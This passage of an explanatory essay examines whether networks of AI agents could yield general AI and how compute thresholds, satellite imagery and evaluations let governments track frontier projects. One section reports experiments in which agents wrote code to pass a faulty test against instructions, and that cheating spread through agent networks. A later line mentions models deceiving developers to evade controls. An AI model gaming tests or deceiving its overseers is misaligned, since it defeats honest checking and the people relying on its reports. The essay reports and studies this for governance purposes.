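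Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with teams of agents on questions that require combining several facts. When both had the same thinking budget, the single agent did best or was statistically tied with the best team at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning.

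They explain the result with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the documents it came from. If the first agent leaves out a date that turns out to matter, the next agent can't recover it from the summary.

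The theorem describes an ideal reader, but real models can overlook facts in a long text, so a team that filters the text well may still do better. The theorem also assumes all the information starts in one place. In a patchwork, agent B might have access to a database that A can't reach, and B's messages would contain information that was never in C. Tran and Kiela's result is therefore good evidence against splitting one model's work among copies of itself, but weak evidence against combining agents that have access to different information.

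Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, using a planner, an executor and a critic that all ran on one small model. After they tuned both systems with the same number of calls to the model, the three-agent system completed 103 of 134 simulated household tasks and the single agent completed 101. The three-agent system also used 1.8 times as many calls per task. Larger models might make better use of a planner, so this is weaker evidence than the other two studies provide.

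### Mixed teams and copies

Patchwork AGI is supposed to combine agents that are good at different things, so teams of different models are a better test. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that teams do better when members are chosen partly for making different mistakes, rather than only for individual quality. In *AgentFugue* (2026), four different models shared notes on long research tasks. All four improved, and the weakest improved most, but each new member also added computation.

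*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found mixed teams among the best choices for their cost on all five benchmarks. But their advantage shrank when they were compared with the best single-model team at the same price, and on software repair some combinations did worse. Kim and colleagues also tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made only of the stronger model, while those that debated scored 2 points higher.

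*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) comes closest to testing the central claim, that a network can do what none of its members can. It compares the scores of four-model teams with the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly alone. On a very hard general exam, that share was 47.5%, while the members averaged 17.6% and the teams scored 28% or 36%, depending on the setup. The teams beat their average member on all five tests but never reached the share that at least one member got right, so they were losing correct answers that a member already had. A patchwork AGI would have to score well above that share. However, the tests used exam questions, not long jobs in which each agent has a tool the others lack.

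Most of today's agents are less varied than this. They are copies of a few general models with different instructions and tools, which is consistent with the criticism of CAIS. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much combining them helps. If the errors of n estimates all correlate at r, averaging them is only as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent estimates. With 30 agents and r = 0.85, that is about 1.2 independent estimates. Adding more agents could not raise it above 1/r, which is also about 1.2.

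*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fitted a curve with this kind of ceiling to teams of up to 30 debating agents. On hard exam questions, the ceiling was 1.18 for teams from one model family and 1.86 for teams that mixed three. This applies to agents that all answer the same question. Copies can still save time by dividing a large job, and agents with different tools can still help each other. But when each copy can already write, program and reason about law, the network gets most of its general ability from the planned project that trained the model, and relatively little from combining narrow parts.

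### Behaviour that nobody planned

Agents in a network can behave in ways they rarely do alone, even if this doesn't make the network more capable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty automatic test that correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents working alone cheated by writing such code 7% of the time, while 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

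Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the next round and 30% did so three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated in that later round instead of 30%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

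Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one where he didn't, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, but he traced this to a single sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. About four-fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on the same OpenAI model. Cheating also didn't spread among all agents or on all tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one, and on a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

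None of this is evidence for patchwork AGI, because the network didn't solve anything its members couldn't. But it is a problem for the second layer of Tomašev and colleagues' safeguards. A certifier who tested the OpenAI model alone would have seen it cheat only occasionally. To find out how it behaves in a team, the certifier would have needed to test it among other agents whose accepted work it could see.

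## How visible the projects are that could produce general AI

Steps 3 and 4 of the four-step argument are that general intelligence takes a large, coordinated project, and that outsiders can see such a project in time to govern it. In the original version, the project was large because many people had to design modules and fit them together. Training has now replaced most of that work, so if frontier projects are still large and visible, it must be for another reason, most obviously the number of chips they use.

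### What a frontier developer uses

Analysts usually count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
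| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Five developers were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the five were using roughly two-fifths of the total. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. It has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

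Training a single model takes much less than this. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users, and Epoch AI thinks most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. But a developer that wants to advance the frontier has to pay for the experiments too.

Building general AI also requires researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier. Barnett (2026) notes that there are few of them in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A government might therefore struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. This difficulty would matter less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

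So step 3 is right about the frontier today, but most of the project is chips, power and experiments, with very little module design.

### Measuring a data centre from orbit

Large data centres are hard to hide because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment sits outdoors. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used this to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China:

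1. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images. The type, size and number of units indicate how much heat a building can shed, and so how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts (MW). Nearly identical buildings in the northern part of the campus had far fewer cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips.
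2. They looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which means the blades were moving. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use.
3. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were available when each building opened, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs.
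4. They converted the total to H100-equivalents. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so Horinger has about 81,000, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore has about 7% of that capacity.

Horinger's working buildings use about 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 18% of the roughly 946 MW that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives for Colossus 2. Comparing the two sites by power alone would have been misleading, because Huawei's chips need more than twice as much electricity for the same work, and a satellite image doesn't show which chips are inside a building.

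The images do give early warning. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Anyone watching the site had twenty months' notice of the new capacity, which is much longer than a typical training run.

Outsiders still miss much of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered an estimated 44% of it in September 2026, at 86 sites. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial sites that the researchers haven't reached yet, rather than in secret ones. But if the world total was at least 15 million H100-equivalents, the database missed over 8 million, more than seven times the capacity of Colossus 2.

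Official records can be incomplete too. In April 2026, civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI over what they believed were 33 gas turbines in Southaven that power its data centres. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Turbines that arrived between the counts may explain some of the difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that nobody should rely only on permits and company publications, and that satellite images could help verify future AI agreements.

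None of this shows who is using the chips or for what. Anthropic rents capacity in the Colossus data centres, for example, but Cleanview's evidence for this is a SpaceX financial filing, not a photograph. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its chips unless sellers have to check who their customers are. Even after a model comes out, outsiders often can't connect it to a site. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models.

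### Laws that count operations

Governments can't observe generality directly, so several have used training compute as a substitute. As a formula, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, the network multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working backwards from the error to find how to change each parameter takes about four more. With 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens, C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × (1.67 × 10^13), or about 10^25 FLOP.

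The table applies the formula to three legal thresholds, with the same amount of text for each. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of full speed.

| Threshold (FLOP) | What it means in law | Parameters | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU: a sign that a model is general-purpose | 1 billion | 29 |
| 10^25 | EU: the model is presumed to pose systemic risk | 100 billion | 2,900 |
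| 10^26 | California: the model is a frontier model | 1 trillion | 29,000 |

At OpenAI's average of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 2,900 chips need about 3 MW, less than a fiftieth of what Horinger uses. Satellite images can therefore reveal the capacity for a frontier run but would probably miss a run of 10^25 FLOP. Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but it could complete such a run in under four days and reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks if all its chips could work together at the same 40% utilization.

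PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) describes the EU's threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute as an "indicative criterion". A model above it that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Above 10^25, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk. According to EUbusiness, developers must notify the EU's AI Office of systemic-risk models without delay, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

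The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect a few days earlier (Mayer Brown, 2026), postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, but enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models went ahead.

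The California law SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

These thresholds are based on the assumption that generality comes from scale. Regulators who apply them don't consider whether a system has modules or whether anybody designed them. If Tooby were right, this would be a mistake, because heavy training wouldn't indicate breadth, and a small team could build a general system from well-chosen parts without coming near any threshold. Cyc, for example, would have fallen below the thresholds even if it had worked.

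But architecture affects the count. In a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the parameters active for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A dense model with 235 billion parameters trained on the same text would have needed about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times the threshold.

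It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a compute threshold. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Where developers had disclosed too little, it estimated the compute from test scores. When checked against models whose compute was known, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold. A regulator who relied on such estimates would sometimes pursue the wrong developer, so the law has to require developers to report their own figures.

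### Catching up with less computation

Better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the computation needed halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the annual reduction at several-fold, and possibly tenfold or more.

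The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how little compute later models need to reach a level an earlier model has already reached. The figure of 60 depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability, and it probably includes gains from copying stronger models as well as from better methods. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, it will take 10^25 in about seven months at the highest rate and about two years and four months at the lowest.

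A small project may benefit less from better methods than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on scale. For very small models (about 10^16 FLOP), ten years of better methods may have reduced the computation needed only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. A covert project with 10^24 FLOP would be a hundred million times larger and would get much more of the benefit. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research showing that the largest advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. Well-funded laboratories are therefore likely to discover such advances first, and smaller projects to adopt them later.

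Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how far this has gone. The ranges around the scores are several points wide:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

According to these figures from Epoch AI, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the computation, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored about 154. Better methods let smaller projects follow the leaders, but the leaders can use the same methods with more chips. A smaller project would therefore get ahead only if it found a much better method and kept it secret.

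Distillation can lower the FLOP count further. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens generated by a stronger model takes only 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule. That figure excludes the computation that went into the stronger model. Because the stronger model must exist first, distillation can only produce models that trail the most capable ones.

Some developers also publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download and run them. These open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), puts one leading open model further behind:

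| Measured by | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The researcher Nathan Lambert warns that a single figure for the gap between open and closed models hides which abilities lag, and he describes open models' position as one of "perpetual catch-up" (*Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, 2026). Even so, all of these estimates are under a year.

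Once a model's weights are published, its use is much harder to observe than its training. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the top open models fit in about one terabyte. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Six months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, partly because it could write Firefox exploits. The tasks were different, and a published fix reveals where the flaw is, but the comparison suggests that restricting one model may only briefly delay the spread of such capabilities.

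Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described a scenario in which a great many people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal thought this more plausible because small teams are usually not far behind large organisations. In that scenario, a government could watch every frontier project and still have only a few months to prepare before others could build AGI too.

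### Spreading the computation out

A developer could also spread training across many smaller sites to avoid having one conspicuous one. Running at 40% of full speed, 29 sites with 1,000 H100s each could together perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a model from 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which would require about 145 such sites over the same period.

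The difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, all the chips share their updates after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an update is about 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Over 100,000 steps, that adds up to 185 days. Newer methods let each site take many steps on its own between exchanges. If the sites share updates only every 500 steps, the total falls to about nine hours.

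Distributed training could in principle reach the frontier without a single conspicuous data center, but it needs at least as many chips as training at one site, and usually more, because it loses some efficiency. Barnett points out that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, which makes new chips fairly easy to track. Smuggled chips are harder to track because they leave no formal records. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might disguise the transfers.

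Developers can also use more computation when a model answers a question and less when they train it. With the same training, OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points higher on Chollet's puzzles when it used about 172 times as much computation per puzzle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that reducing the computation per answer tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training computation. If the reverse also holds, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 or more by using ten times as much computation per answer.

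Extra thinking can help a weaker model match the leading models on some tasks, mainly those where it can check its own attempts. The leading developers use it too, so it doesn't necessarily help others catch up. Extra thinking is also harder to see from outside, because separate answers can be produced independently on chips in different places.

Networks of agents with no single owner would be the hardest to see, because no training run produces the network and the thresholds apply only to each model in it. Such a patchwork AGI could in principle be more capable than frontier models. So far, though, teams of agents have usually done little better than their best member at equal cost, and the members are mostly copies of models from a few developers already visible to outsiders.

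### The dispute over compute thresholds

The best-known case for governing AI through computation is GovAI's 2024 paper on computing power, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. They argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because large numbers of chips are detectable, governments can deny people access to them, chips can be counted, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. By contrast, someone can memorize an algorithm and take it out of a laboratory.

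Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, objected in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is weak and keeps changing. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones, and developers can improve a model considerably after the main training run. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk. Kimi K2.5 scored far above GPT-4 with about a quarter of the training compute, which supports her first point.

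A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It also estimates that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover about 15 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload stable, but as methods improve, it would also exempt models more capable than those the regulator worried about a few years earlier.

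In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord warned that if developers improve models mainly by using more computation per answer, training compute will be a poorer guide to what a model can do, and rules based on it could stop working. He also argued that if the most powerful uses of a model are expensive, stealing or downloading its weights is less dangerous, because whoever has them must still pay to run it.

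Barnett's paper gives a partial reply, which is that if a dangerous amount of thinking takes a lot of computation, it may be possible only in large data centres that governments would already be monitoring. This reply works for an attack that needs thousands of chips, but not for one that costs $1,000. Barnett also concedes much of Hooker's case, since he accepts that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds and monitoring smaller clusters as methods improve, and restrict some research as well. He thinks governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

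Hooker and Ord show that training compute is a poor measure of danger. It works better for finding the few developers who might build something new and dangerous. Regulators can then ask them more specific questions about their models. The laws already work partly this way, since passing a compute threshold mainly triggers duties to test and report.

### Finding out what a model can do

A government that knows about a data centre and the training run inside it still doesn't know what the model can do. The developer may not know either, because some abilities appear without anyone aiming for them.

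Independent tests help show how capable a project's models are. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and put the gap at about eight months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and DeepSeek couldn't have trained on the ones that weren't public. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

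To combine the tests, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

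Such tests can also correct exaggerated fears. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, with its weights due by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker at cybersecurity than the newest frontier models.

But a test result tends to understate what a model can do. CAISI limited how much V4 Pro could write on each task, and a determined user could pay for more. Evaluators also test only for abilities that somebody has thought of, and they need access to the model. CAISI could run V4 Pro itself because DeepSeek had published the weights, but it can't do that with a model that a company uses only internally.

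Reporting duties can fill part of this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission has also set up a confidential channel for people who work with developers to report violations. Such channels matter because a regulator who depends on a developer's own reports has few other ways to learn what those reports leave out.

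Incident reports provide evidence from real use and can reveal an ability or tendency that nobody had thought to test for. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.
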